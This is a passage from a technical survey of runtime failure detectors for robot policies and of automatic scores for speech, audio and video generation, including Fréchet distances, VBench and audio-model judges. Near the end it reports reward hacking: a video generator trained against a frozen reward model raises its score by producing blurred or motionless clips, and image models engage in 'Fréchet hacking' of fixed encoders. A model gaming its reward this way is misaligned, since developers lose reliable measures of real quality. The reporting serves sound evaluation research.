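Plan A differs from the old plan by 0, 0, 1 and 0, so its error is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.25. Plan B swings to the other side of the post and differs by 1, 5, 8 and 10, so its error is (1 + 25 + 64 + 100)/4 = 47.5.

Developers often choose the alarm threshold by conformal calibration, which uses scores from successful runs. Suppose the robot completes the task nine times, and the largest errors in those runs, in order, are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 2.4 and 6.0. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, the developer uses the score with this rank as the threshold:

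rank = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Here n is the number of successful runs. With n = 9 and α = 0.2, the rank is 8 and the threshold is 2.4. Plan B triggers an alarm and plan A doesn't.

If a tenth successful run is of the same kind as the other nine, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It exceeds 2.4 only if it is one of the two largest, so the probability of a false alarm is 2 in 10. This probability applies to the whole run, because calibration uses the largest error in each run.

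The false-alarm guarantee covers only successful runs that resemble the calibration runs, so new lighting or an unfamiliar object can cause more false alarms. It also puts no limit on missed failures. Guaranteeing a lower false-alarm rate takes more calibration runs. With ten, the lowest rate that can be guaranteed is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, by setting the threshold at the highest score. Guaranteeing 5 percent takes at least 19 runs.

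A raw error also does not reflect how delicate the movement is. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the average disagreement by the distance the gripper travels over the same stretch. Plan A has an average disagreement of 0.25 centimetres over 4 centimetres of travel, so it scores about 0.06. The same disagreement in a slow movement of half a centimetre would score 0.5, eight times as much.

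They also smooth the score, since a healthy policy sometimes changes its plan:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest reading

If the score starts at zero, a single reading of 10 raises it to only 1, while ten such readings in a row raise it to 6.5. Seligmann and colleagues compared this one-sample score with STAC, which they gave 32 samples per step. They measured accuracy by the area under a precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On a real task with blocks, using a policy called X-VLA, their score reached 0.92 and STAC reached 0.35. On a drawer task with another policy, π0.5, STAC did better, with 0.72 against 0.62. So extra samples don't reliably make a consistency check more accurate.

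### When the policy is steadily wrong

Suppose the old plan leads to the wrong bowl and the new plan repeats it exactly. The differences between the plans are all zero, which is the best possible score. More samples don't help if they all lead to that bowl too. A consistency check compares the policy's plans only with one another, so it has no information about the goal.

STAC caught only 44 percent of steady failures in Agia's simulated tests. Sentinel's second detector is meant to catch the rest. It gives a vision-language model, such as GPT-4o, the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model reasons about the robot's progress and outputs either "ok" or "failure". Sentinel raises an alarm if either detector does. Together, the two detectors caught 93 percent of the steady failures, with a 7 percent increase in the false-alarm rate.

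Agia also tested Sentinel on a real mobile robot that pushes a chair to a table. The results table covers ten successful and ten failed runs, so each run counts for ten percentage points within its group.

| Detector | Failures caught | Successes without a false alarm | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of sampled commands | 60% | 90% | 10.7 s |
| STAC | 80% | 90% | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o watching video | 90% | 100% | 12.9 s |
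| Sentinel | 100% | 90% | 9.6 s |

Adding a second detector can lower accuracy. In a simulated box-closing task with mostly erratic failures, STAC alone classified 96 percent of runs correctly. Sentinel, which combines STAC with a vision-language model, classified 91 percent correctly because the vision-language model added false alarms. When that model received a single image instead of video, it flagged every successful run as a failure. GPT-4o also took 14 seconds on average to reply, which is too slow to prevent a collision.

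Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, get a much faster estimate of progress from the policy's own activations, the numbers that its network computes on the way to an action. They label each moment of a successful demonstration with the share of the task that remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. Then they fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict that share. While the robot works, the monitor calculates how far behind schedule it is:

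lag = predicted share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

where t is the current step and μ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs take 200 steps on average, 40 percent of the task should remain at step 120. If the probe's estimate is 75 percent, the lag is 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when the lag passes a threshold set from successful demonstrations.

The probe takes about 0.03 milliseconds, compared with 550 for Robometer, a vision-language model trained to judge robots' progress. In simulation, the probe had an AUC of 0.91, and STAC had 0.48 on the same runs. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance.

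Bhardwaj and colleagues then tested six tasks on a real arm, scoring individual moments instead of whole runs. The probe's overall AUC was 0.78, slightly above the 0.75 of a version of Robometer they had trained further on both successes and failures. But for pouring coffee beans without spilling them, the probe's AUC was only 0.26, well below chance. They suggest that a few spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the activations much. However, a probe trained only on other tasks scored 0.84 on the same task. Each task had 20 runs, so the figures for single tasks aren't very reliable.

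A progress probe may also fail to detect an error that the policy has missed. If the policy's activations are much the same whether or not the cup is in the gripper, the probe will show normal progress even when the robot misses its grasp and moves on.

### Learning from failed runs

The monitors described so far need only successful runs for calibration or training, while SAFE also learns from failures. It uses the policy's internal features from the last layer before the network produces an action. *SAFE* reports that the features of failing runs gather in one "failure zone", even across different tasks. A small network learns to turn these features into a failure score. One version adds up the scores from each step, and the other uses an LSTM to keep a running memory of the features. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a conformal threshold, which varies over the run because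 scores change with the stage of the task even in successful runs.

The first version reached an average AUC of 0.78 across four simulated settings on tasks outside its training set, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative, which has no trained network and measures whether the current features are closer to stored successes or stored failures. SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step.

SAFE's training labels are crude because every step of a failed run counts as a failure. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the good grasp gets the same label as the drop. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to find the point where a run went wrong, without human labels for that point. Training pushes the highest failure score in a failed run above the highest in a successful run. It also finds the sharpest rise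 in score within a failed run and pushes the average score after it above the average before it. The inputs and alarm rule are much like SAFE's.

The table shows balanced accuracy on tasks outside the training set. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without a false alarm, so a detector that always raises an alarm would score 50 percent.

| Policy and tasks | SAFE | Hide-and-Seek |
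|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated (LIBERO-10) | 77.5% | 83.4% |
| π0, simulated (LIBERO-10) | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| π0.5, simulated (VLABench) | 64.1% | 71.3% |
| π0.5, real robot, cubes | 79.7% | 91.4% |
| π0.5, real robot, kitchen | 87.8% | 97.2% |

On the cube tasks that were in the training set, SAFE was slightly ahead, with 99.2 percent against 96.6.

Park and colleagues also tested an open vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as a monitor. It reached 71 percent accuracy and took 2.3 seconds per step. Their own detector reached 84 percent and took a thousandth of a second. But they counted a run as a predicted failure if the vision-language model flagged even one frame. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of frames, independently of one another, 39 percent of successful 50-frame runs would be counted as failures. A less strict rule might have narrowed the gap in accuracy, but not in speed.

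### Using only the commands

SAFE, Hide-and-Seek and the progress probe all need access to the policy's internals, which the developer of a closed model may not provide. ActProbe needs only the commands, the elapsed time and a description of the task. It combines the consistency error from the worked example with the size of the current chunk:

size = √(sum of the squares of all numbers in the chunk)

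Huang and colleagues include size because oversized corrections often precede a failure. A network with about 24,000 parameters, trained on successful and failed runs, turns these inputs into a probability of failure. The monitor tracks the highest probability so far and raises an alarm when that value passes a conformal threshold, which by default allows false alarms in 15 percent of successful runs. Because size and elapsed time are also inputs, ActProbe could in principle detect a stalled robot, which a pure consistency check would miss.

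A quarter of the way through a run, the ActProbe detector separated failures from successes with an average AUC of 0.74 on simulated tasks outside the training set, compared with 0.65 for SAFE. However, ActProbe relies heavily on the task description. On coffee-making tasks, replacing the description with one from an unrelated kind of task cut its AUC from 0.82 to 0.40.

ActProbe performed poorly on a real robot. Huang and colleagues applied detectors they had trained in simulation to 24 recorded attempts by a humanoid robot to pick up a pear or a milk carton. ActProbe classified 11 correctly, SAFE five and a one-sample version of STAC one. Huang and colleagues present this as successful transfer because ActProbe did best. But ActProbe did worse than the better of two simple rules, always raising an alarm or never raising one. One of these must have been correct at least 12 times, because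 every attempt either failed or succeeded. The robot and objects were new to the detectors, and the threshold came entirely from simulation, so a few calibration runs on the real robot might have helped.

### Uncertainty with and without token probabilities

In text models, token probabilities help predict errors and take little compute to check. An answer is more likely to be wrong if the chosen token had a low probability or if the probability was spread over many tokens, which is usually measured by entropy, −Σ p·log p. Robot policies that output tokens also produce these probabilities, and *SAFE* tested them on two such policies, OpenVLA and π0-FAST. The table shows the AUC on simulated tasks outside the training set.

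| Score | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely token | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Average entropy | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| STAC, 10 samples | – | 0.85 |
| SAFE | 0.73 | 0.80 |

STAC doesn't apply to OpenVLA, which outputs one action at a time and so has no overlapping plans to compare. Park and colleagues also found that token scores were close to useless for OpenVLA, with balanced accuracy between 49 and 53 percent.

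One likely reason is that entropy ignores how far apart the possible actions are. Suppose a policy with 256 bins for a joint splits its probability evenly between two of them. The entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, whether the bins are neighbours or at opposite ends of the range. The uncertainty between neighbouring bins is less than a degree and harmless, but with opposite bins the joint could move to either end of its range. Like consistency checks, token probabilities can also miss a policy that is consistently wrong, because it can assign a high probability to every wrong token.

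Diffusion and flow-matching policies don't provide even this signal, because many different paths from noise could lead to the same chunk. To find the chunk's probability density, the software would have to account for all of them, which Agia describes as challenging. A monitor therefore can't look up how likely the chosen movement was, calculate the entropy directly or compare two plans by formula. It has to estimate these quantities from samples, and drawing ten samples instead of one makes π0 about 1.5 times slower, according to *SAFE*. Even a known density would be harder to interpret than a token's probability, because its value depends on the units (100 per metre is the same density as 1 per centimetre).

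*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector called FIPER that estimates entropy from samples. It draws a batch of action chunks, sorts the predicted gripper positions into bins and calculates how widely they are spread across the bins. Entropy is a better measure of the policy's uncertainty than variance. If half the samples pass a post at −1 and half at +1, the variance is 1 and the entropy is 0.69. If the samples are spread evenly over eight bins between −1 and +1, the variance falls to about 0.3, but the entropy rises to 2.08. Variance would make the second policy look more certain than the first, even though it has no clear plan.

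FIPER also checks whether the camera images look unfamiliar. One network with random, fixed weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network, trained on successful runs, predicts that list. The prediction error tends to be larger for unfamiliar scenes. FIPER adds up this error and the policy's uncertainty separately over a short recent window and raises an alarm only if both totals are too high, because a policy can often handle a new scene and may be briefly uncertain in a normal run.

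FIPER's balanced accuracy was 78 percent over five tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel, compared with 68 percent for STAC. With a simple time-varying threshold, which had no conformal guarantee, FIPER detected 91 percent of failures but also raised a false alarm in 35 percent of successful runs. With a conformal band, false alarms fell to 16 percent, but FIPER detected only 72 percent of failures and the alarms came later.

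A check for unfamiliar images could miss a frozen camera, because the picture it keeps sending may look normal. *ActFovea* (2026) instead checks whether the movement in the images matches the arm's movement. When the researchers replayed old images to the policy, the system brought the robot to a safe stop in every trial.

### How early the alarms come

Most studies report when an alarm came as a share of the run, which doesn't show how long before the failure it came (its lead time). An alarm at 60 percent of a 30-second run comes at 18 seconds, which is useful if the robot drops a pot at 20 seconds but not if it dropped the pot at 15.

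Römer and colleagues found that adding up a detector's scores over the whole run, as STAC does, can raise accuracy but makes alarms come much later. They attribute this mainly to failed runs lasting longer. Suppose each comparison adds about 1 to the total, a successful run takes 20 comparisons, and a failed run continues to a time limit of 40. A threshold of 22 would catch every failure, but only after a successful run would have ended, so a timer would work equally well.

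Bhardwaj and colleagues show how many failures each detector had caught by different points in simulated runs, with the false-alarm rate held at 5 percent.

| Detector | A quarter of the run | Half | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE with running memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, further trained | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

Each of the three detectors had caught less than 40 percent of failures by the halfway point. Some failures begin after that, so no detector could have caught them all by then, but more than a quarter were still undetected at the end.

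A monitor might warn of a failure earlier if it assesses a movement before the robot makes it. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) first train a network to estimate the risk of failure from the current camera images. A second network uses the proposed chunk of commands to predict what the first network's internal summary of the scene will be after the robot carries out those commands. The monitor scores both the present and the predicted scene, and raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold.

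With OpenVLA on simulated tasks, ReAP raised alarms after 33 percent of the run on average, compared with 64 percent for SAFE and 81 percent for FIPER. These averages count a missed failure as 100 percent. ReAP's balanced accuracy was 77 percent, compared with 69 percent for SAFE and 81 percent for FIPER. With π0, ReAP no longer had an advantage over SAFE, with alarms after 40 percent of the run for ReAP and 38 percent for SAFE, and a balanced accuracy of about 87 percent for both.

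## Automatic scores for sound, video and motion

Developers of text models rely on three automatic checks. Exact match compares an answer with a reference answer, perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, and unit tests check whether generated code works. Each has a rough counterpart for continuous outputs. A speech recogniser can turn sound back into words for a program to compare with a reference, likelihood can in principle extend perplexity to real numbers, and a robot's task, such as putting a cup on a shelf, can be scored as a success or failure. These checks miss much of what can go wrong in sound or video, so developers also predict listeners' ratings, compare voices, and measure the statistical distance between sets of real and generated clips.

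### Three scores for speech

The word error rate is the closest speech score to exact match:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a speech recogniser's transcript, divided by the number of words in the intended text. If a system should read "Your appointment is on Tuesday" and the transcript is "Your appointment is on a Thursday", one word is wrong and one is extra, so the rate is 2/5, or 40 percent. Skipped, repeated and garbled words raise the rate. It doesn't measure voice or tone, and training a system only to lower it can make speech monotone.

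Predicted listener ratings are meant to measure how speech sounds. A mean opinion score (MOS) is the average rating listeners give a recording, usually from 1 to 5. Networks such as UTMOS, NISQA and DNSMOS learn from rated recordings to predict that average for a new one. They respond to noise and distortion, but a cleaner recording isn't necessarily a better reply. In SPEARBench, one such predictor rated every voice system well above real people in conversation.

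Speaker similarity can reveal a change of voice that the other two scores miss, but it also responds to recording conditions. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (Koudounas, Futami and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can lose points for removing background noise, because its clean output no longer resembles the noisy source.

### How far speech scores agree

The same paper, from June 2026, introduces COMPASS, a framework for testing systems that hear a sentence in one language and speak it in another. It applies 46 metrics to 1,248 combinations of model and language. Many of the metrics are redundant. The researchers grouped those that ranked systems in nearly the same order (a correlation above 0.85) and kept ten for each direction of translation, into or out of English. Rankings from the ten had a correlation above 0.80 with those from all 46.

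Correlations between metrics for different aspects of speech were much lower, mostly below 0.5. The best and worst systems differed by more than 30 percent on naturalness and on preserving the speaker's voice, but by only a few points on translation quality, so they would look about equal on translation scores alone.

Koudounas and colleagues then compared the metrics with human ratings of 138 clips from dubbing, podcasts and medical conversations. Translation metrics were among the best predictors for podcasts and medical speech, while timing and prosody metrics did best for dubbing. UTMOS and NISQA showed either almost no correlation or a negative correlation with the ratings in all three settings. In dubbing, NISQA's correlation with ratings of how well emotion was preserved was −0.90, perhaps because very clean synthetic speech loses expression. No metric reliably predicted whether people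 would trust a medical translation, although the raters agreed closely with one another on this.

These correlations come from rankings of only four or five systems. Four systems can be ranked in 24 ways, so a useless metric has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the listeners' ranking exactly. If all 46 metrics were useless, about two would still match by luck on each question. The paper's perfect correlations for a few metrics therefore deserve little weight. The poor results for rating predictors are more convincing because they recur in three settings, though with largely the same systems.

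### The Fréchet distance

A Fréchet distance compares a whole set of generated clips with a set of real ones. A pretrained network, the encoder, first turns each clip into a list of numbers called features. Software then calculates the mean of each feature and the covariances, which describe how the features vary together. It treats each set as a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, and calculates

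FD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where μ is the list of means, Σ is the table of covariances, r and g stand for real and generated, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the table. Lower is better. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) uses features from an image classifier, the Fréchet video distance (FVD) usually uses an action-recognition network called I3D, and the Fréchet audio distance (FAD) originally used a sound classifier called VGGish.

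With a single feature, the formula reduces to

FD = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature is speaking rate. Real clips average 150 words per minute with a standard deviation of 20, and generated clips average 156 with a standard deviation of 12. The distance is 6² + 8² = 100. The lack of variety contributes more than the faster speech, but someone who sees only the 100 can't tell.

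Google Research's *Audio and Visual Quality Measurement Using Fréchet Distance* reports that the audio and video versions of this metric correlate highly with human judgments, based on 69,000 comparisons of audio clips and 10,000 of videos. But the audio version was built to evaluate music enhancement, which cleans up degraded recordings. Developers now use it to evaluate music and sounds generated from text prompts.

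The distance also depends on how many clips are used to calculate it. I3D produces 400 features, so the software must estimate 80,200 variances and covariances, and errors in those estimates tend to raise the distance. *Beyond FVD* (Luo, Favero et al., 2024) reports that the score took about 4,350 clips of human actions to settle to within 5 percent. *KAD* (Chung, Eu et al., 2025) notes that a developer could get a better score just by generating more clips.

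### Two bad sets with a perfect score

The formula uses only means and covariances, so it can't separate sets that share them. Take the same real speech, with a bell-shaped spread of speaking rates around 150 words per minute and a standard deviation of 20, and two generated sets of 32 clips:

| Set | Clips and speaking rates | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 at 130, 16 at 170 | 150 | 20 |
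| B | 30 at 150, one at 70, one at 230 | 150 | 20 |

Model A speaks at only two speeds, neither of them normal. Model B speaks at exactly the same rate in almost all its clips, but one clip is very slow and another is very fast. Both models' clips have a Fréchet distance of zero from the real speech and from each other. Real features don't follow a Gaussian distribution closely enough to rule such cases out. Luo and colleagues tested I3D features from 11 video datasets, and all 11 failed every test for a Gaussian distribution.

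Chung and colleagues' alternative for audio, the Kernel Audio Distance, drops the Gaussian assumption. It compares clips in pairs with a kernel k, which is 1 for identical clips and falls towards 0 as they get further apart:

MMD² = E[k(g, g′)] + E[k(r, r′)] − 2E[k(g, r)]

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2s²)

E is the average over pairs, and s sets how quickly similarity decreases. With s = 20, about the typical gap between two real clips in the example, the squared distance between sets A and B is 0.31. It would be zero only for identical distributions.

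The choice of kernel matters. *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (2018), which introduced FVD, also proposed a kernel version for video with k = (aᵀb + 1)³. That kernel compares only averages, spread and skew. Sets A and B are symmetrical, like the real speech, so the cubic kernel would also give them a perfect score.

### Why video scores favour good frames over good motion

Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, made two damaged copies of a set of real videos. In one, they warped all the frames of a video in the same way. In the other, the warping was slightly milder but changed from frame to frame, so the video visibly wobbled. The wobbling copy looked worse but got a better (lower) FVD, 310.5 against 317.1 for the steady copy. When the researchers matched the quality of single frames more closely, wobble raised FVD, but only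 by 17 percent on one set of videos of human actions and by 4 percent on a set of videos of faces.

They also tested videos with no motion. They generated 16,384 clips with the model DIGAN, froze each on its first frame, and picked 2,048 to make the score as low as possible. The table shows the results for time-lapse videos of the sky, with the usual I3D features and with features from VideoMAE-v2, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of videos.

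| Generated videos | FVD with I3D | FVD with VideoMAE-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | 157 | 175 |
| Frozen, picked at random | 231 | 408 |
| Frozen, picked for a low score | 116 | 363 |

With I3D, the best-scoring sky videos were still pictures, but for most other combinations of model and dataset, even the selected frozen clips scored worse than moving ones. Ge and colleagues attribute the bias to I3D's training. It was trained to name human actions, and it can recognise "playing saxophone" from the saxophone without using the player's movements.

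Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, confirmed the bias by splitting the distance into contributions from different directions in the feature space. For flickering videos with motion blur, ten directions linked to appearance carried 66 percent of the distance under I3D, and ten linked to flicker carried 27 percent. Under VideoMAE-v2, the figures were 18 and 61 percent. (The two groups overlap, so they needn't add up to 100.)

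Their method also explains why more denoising steps can worsen the FID of images while improving their scores from a predictor of human preference. In one test, about two thirds of the increase in FID came from a single direction, because the generated pictures had moved towards simple scenes with one subject, while the reference photographs were cluttered. A higher distance can therefore mean that the output differs more from the reference set without looking worse.

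Several alternatives to I3D-based FVD exist. Ge and colleagues keep the formula but replace the I3D features with VideoMAE-v2 features. Luo and colleagues propose JEDi, which combines a different video encoder with a kernel distance. Its score stabilized after about 700 clips, compared with 4,350 for FVD, and agreed with human ratings 34 percent better on average. *Fréchet Video Motion Distance* (2024) applies the FVD formula to motion features computed from the speeds and accelerations of points tracked across frames. None of these has displaced the original, and *GAD* (October 2026), a paper on consistent video generation, still reports FVD with I3D.

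### Choosing an encoder for audio

*An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* (Jeong, 2026) reports FAD calculated with six encoders on recordings of speech and everyday sounds that were damaged in known ways. The table shows four encoders' responses on a scale from 0 (no response) to 1 (that encoder's strongest response to any damage tested).

| Encoder | What it learned to do | Noise, muffling and echo | Reversed or shuffled sound |
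|---|---|---|---|
| AudioMAE | Fill in hidden parts of sounds | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| EnCodec | Compress sound | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| VGGish | Classify sounds | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Whisper | Transcribe speech | 0.15 | 0.50 |

A good transcriber has to ignore noise, so FAD computed with Whisper features barely changes when noise is added. With EnCodec features, it barely changes when a recording is cut into pieces and shuffled. With VGGish features, FAD can be too sensitive. Raising the pitch by one semitone, which listeners usually accept, produced a response of 0.36 with VGGish, compared with 0.04 with Whisper. A developer who trained a model to lower FAD with VGGish might narrow its pitch range unnecessarily. Jeong's experiment didn't include listeners, so it shows which changes each encoder reacts to but not how much people would mind them.

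*Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (Huang, Novack and colleagues, 2025) tested standard FAD directly against listeners' choices between music models and found a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of only 0.14. If there are no ties, FAD put 57 percent of pairs of models in the same order as listeners did. The paper's own score, MAD, reached 0.62, or 81 percent. MAD sorts features into clusters and compares the share of real and generated clips in each, a method borrowed from MAUVE, a metric for generated text. It could separate sets A and B above, since their clips would fall into different clusters.

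Part of MAD's gain comes from a better encoder. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025) found that the ordinary Fréchet distance, with an encoder trained on music and text, matched listeners' views of quality better than any other metric it tested. But *MuQ-Eval* (2026) notes that every metric in that study misranked at least one system. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) advises readers to ask for the encoder, the reference set and the number of clips before they believe a ranking.

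### Why likelihood doesn't fill the gap

Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p over the tokens of a real text, where p is the probability that the model gave each token. It needs no encoder or reference set of features. Some speech tests also use the model's probabilities, for example to check whether it gives a grammatical spoken sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. De Seyssel and Dhekane's taxonomy lists assigning such probabilities as a requirement that only some models meet. Models that generate codec tokens meet it, but their probabilities apply to one codec's tokens, so perplexity can't be used to rank models with different codecs.

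A flow-matching model has no list of probabilities to look up. In principle, software can run generation backwards, from the finished output x₁ to the noise x₀ it would have come from, and calculate

log p(x₁) = log p₀(x₀) − ∫₀¹ div v(x_t, t) dt

Here p₀ is the density of the noise, and div v, the divergence of the velocity, is the rate at which the flow pushes neighbouring points apart, which lowers the density. In one dimension, a flow that halves every distance doubles the density and adds 0.69 to log p. For one of Wan's five-second clips, the divergence is a sum of 4.8 million derivatives at every step, so software estimates it with random probes. Diffusion models that add fresh noise at each step usually give only a lower bound on log p.

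Even an exact log p would be hard to compare between models, because it is computed on the latents and depends on their scale. If two encoders were identical except that one produced latents ten times as large, that encoder's log p for the same clip would be about 11 million lower.

A high likelihood also doesn't guarantee good output. If model A generates excellent speech, and model B behaves like A in 1 percent of attempts and produces static in the other 99 percent, then B gives every real recording at least a hundredth of the density that A does. Its log-likelihood is therefore at most ln 100, or about 4.6, lower. Spread over the 48,000 audio samples in two seconds of speech, that is a difference of about 0.0001 per sample, so the two models would look equally good on this measure.

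Picking the most likely output can also produce something unlike any real example. In a recording of steady hiss, each sample varies randomly around zero, and zero is its most likely value, so the most likely recording of hiss is silence.

### VBench and other sets of scores

VBench scores individual videos on separate qualities, including whether the subject and background stay consistent, whether the picture flickers, how smooth the motion is and how good the frames look. According to *InstanceV* (2025), the smoothness score comes from a network that predicts frames from their neighbours. The score falls as the actual frames differ more from the predictions, so jitter and sudden jumps lower it.

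A frozen video is perfectly predictable and its subject never changes, so it should score very well on smoothness and consistency. VBench has a separate score, dynamic degree, for how often videos contain substantial motion, but it helps only if developers report it. *GAD* uses five VBench scores, none of which rewards movement, although its separate check on camera movement would detect a frozen clip. More motion isn't always better, and *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, VMBench, that checks whether the amount of motion suits the prompt.

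Scoring videos one at a time also can't reveal a lack of variety. If a model generates the same red car whenever someone asks for a car, each clip can score well, but a Fréchet distance would rise.

### Task success for robots

A robot's success rate is the closest thing to a unit test. In simulation, a program can check from a cup's position whether it is on the shelf. On a real robot, this check requires a person or a camera. Success rate is hard to game because it depends on the physical result.

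Real robot trials are slow, so evaluations include few of them. If a robot succeeds in eight of ten attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 44 to 97 percent. Reliably distinguishing a policy that succeeds 80 percent of the time from one that succeeds 90 percent of the time takes about 200 trials of each. Robot trials also can't be repeated exactly, as most unit tests can, because lighting, friction and object positions vary between attempts.

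A success rate also leaves out how the robot performed the task. If a robot scrapes a person's hand while delivering a cup to a shelf, the trial still counts as a success. A table of success rates would also not distinguish safety stops, like those in Yu and colleagues' charger trials, from harmless misses. Developers need to count collisions, excessive force and stops alongside successes.

For video models that predict the results of a robot's actions, *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) lists mostly the video scores above, including FVD and its kernel and motion versions. Those scores can show that a predicted grasp looks realistic, but not that a real gripper would hold the object.

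### Video models trained against a score

Weaknesses in a score do more damage once developers train a model to raise it. *CoRe* (2026) documents this in a video generator. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs of videos in which one was preferred, froze it, and trained the generator to raise the reward model's score. The score rose rapidly, but the videos began to blur around step 15, developed a grid pattern by step 24 and collapsed by step 100.

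Developers often try to prevent such a collapse by continuing to train on real videos at the same time. In *CoRe*, that made the failure slower and harder to see:

| | Start | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.636 | 0.742 |
| Dynamic degree | 68.1 | 27.8 |
| Imaging quality | 67.9 | 64.2 |

The video generator got higher rewards by producing videos with less motion. Halfway through training, the reward model gave generated videos an average score of 0.753 and real ones 0.554. As with Han and colleagues' fixed reward model for Cantonese speech, its training data contained nothing like the generator's new output. A similar remedy is to update the reward model along with the generator.

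The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists similar artifacts, such as blank images, blurry frames and motionless clips. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that images with unrealistic artifacts scored highly under every type of reward it tested, whether for beauty or for matching the prompt. Adding a second reward that penalizes artifacts reduced them. One cause, according to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), is leftover noise from the sampling process, which can be mistaken for fine texture. Another is inconsistent human labels, which can teach a video reward model superficial shortcuts.

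Fréchet distances have the same weakness. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) trained image models to lower the distance directly. This improved the pictures and turned a multi-step model into a single-step one, with the FID falling from around 300 to 0.72. But the model with the best FID often didn't produce the best-looking pictures, and training with newer encoders gave better pictures with worse FIDs. *AdvFD* (2026) calls the underlying problem "Fréchet hacking", where a model matches the statistics of a fixed encoder but differences the encoder can't detect remain. The paper counters this by continually changing the encoder during training.

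### Brief and late failures

Most of these scores average over time, so a brief failure may have little effect on them. Suppose each frame of a ten-second, 240-frame video has a quality score of 70, except for half a second in which a face melts and the score drops to 20. The average is 67.5, the same as for a video that is very slightly soft throughout. FAD usually averages an encoder's features over each clip before comparing them, so a half-second burst of static in a 30-second clip has a weight of one sixtieth. Sampling makes this worse. *GAD* calculates FID on every fourth frame, so a one-frame flash has a three in four chance of being missed.

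An average over a set of clips can hide a bad clip, just as an average over one clip can hide a bad second. In *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation*, Gui, Gamper and colleagues (2023) calculated the distance separately for each song, which helped to find outliers. Reporting the score for a clip's worst second next to its average would expose a brief fault such as a melting face.

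Detecting failures that appear late in an output requires scores at successive points, as with the first drift time for long videos. *Inference-based GAN Video Generation* (2025) splits long videos into segments of 16 frames and calculates FVD for each. This method can still miss failures if the encoder is unsuitable. Ge and colleagues examined DIGAN's sky videos well beyond the 16 frames it was trained on, where a repeating diagonal pattern appears. FVD with I3D features improved from 156 for the first 16 frames to 142 for frames 128 to 144, while FVD with VideoMAE-v2 features worsened from 133 to 151.

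For robot video models, *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) places a grid of 256 points on the first frame and reports the share that software can still track at each step. A sudden drop shows when the scene starts to lose coherence, though points also disappear when the camera turns away or an arm blocks them.

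## AI models as judges of speech and video

Fréchet distances and predicted ratings don't measure whether a reply suits an upset caller. For open-ended questions like this, developers of text models often use a model judge, an AI model that scores or compares other models' outputs. It might read two chatbot answers and pick the better one, for much less than a human rater would cost.

Several current models accept sound or video as input, so developers now also use them as judges. But the recording may not affect the verdict, because a speech judge can often infer a speaker's mood from the words alone, and a video judge can infer from the prompt how a scene should end.

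### Same words, different tone

*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) tested speech judges with counterfactual audits, which change one feature of the input and check whether the verdict changes as it should. Each item has two recordings of a user saying the same words with different emotions, and two assistant replies, one suited to each recording.

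Suppose a user says, "They moved my interview to Friday." If the user sounds pleased, the assistant might welcome the extra time to prepare. If the user sounds upset, it might offer to help request another date. A judge that has only the transcript has no basis for choosing between these replies, so it will be right half the time on average.

The audit presents the items in two formats. In the pairwise format, which is closest to normal use, the judge gets one recording and picks the better of two replies. In the matching format, it gets both recordings and both replies and pairs them up. Guessing scores 50 percent in either format.

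The single-turn task has 189 sentences, each in two emotions. The multi-turn task uses conversations of about ten turns in which the user becomes frustrated at one of two points. For example, a user might ask for a quiet hotel and an early train and get neither. If the frustration starts after the hotel booking, the right reply deals with the hotel. The transcript is the same either way, so only the voice shows which failure caused the frustration.

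The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the judges were prompted to pay attention to emotion. People took only the pairwise version of the test.

| Judge | Single-turn, one version | Single-turn, both versions | Multi-turn, one version | Multi-turn, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3 | 91.0 | 51.6 | 66.4 |
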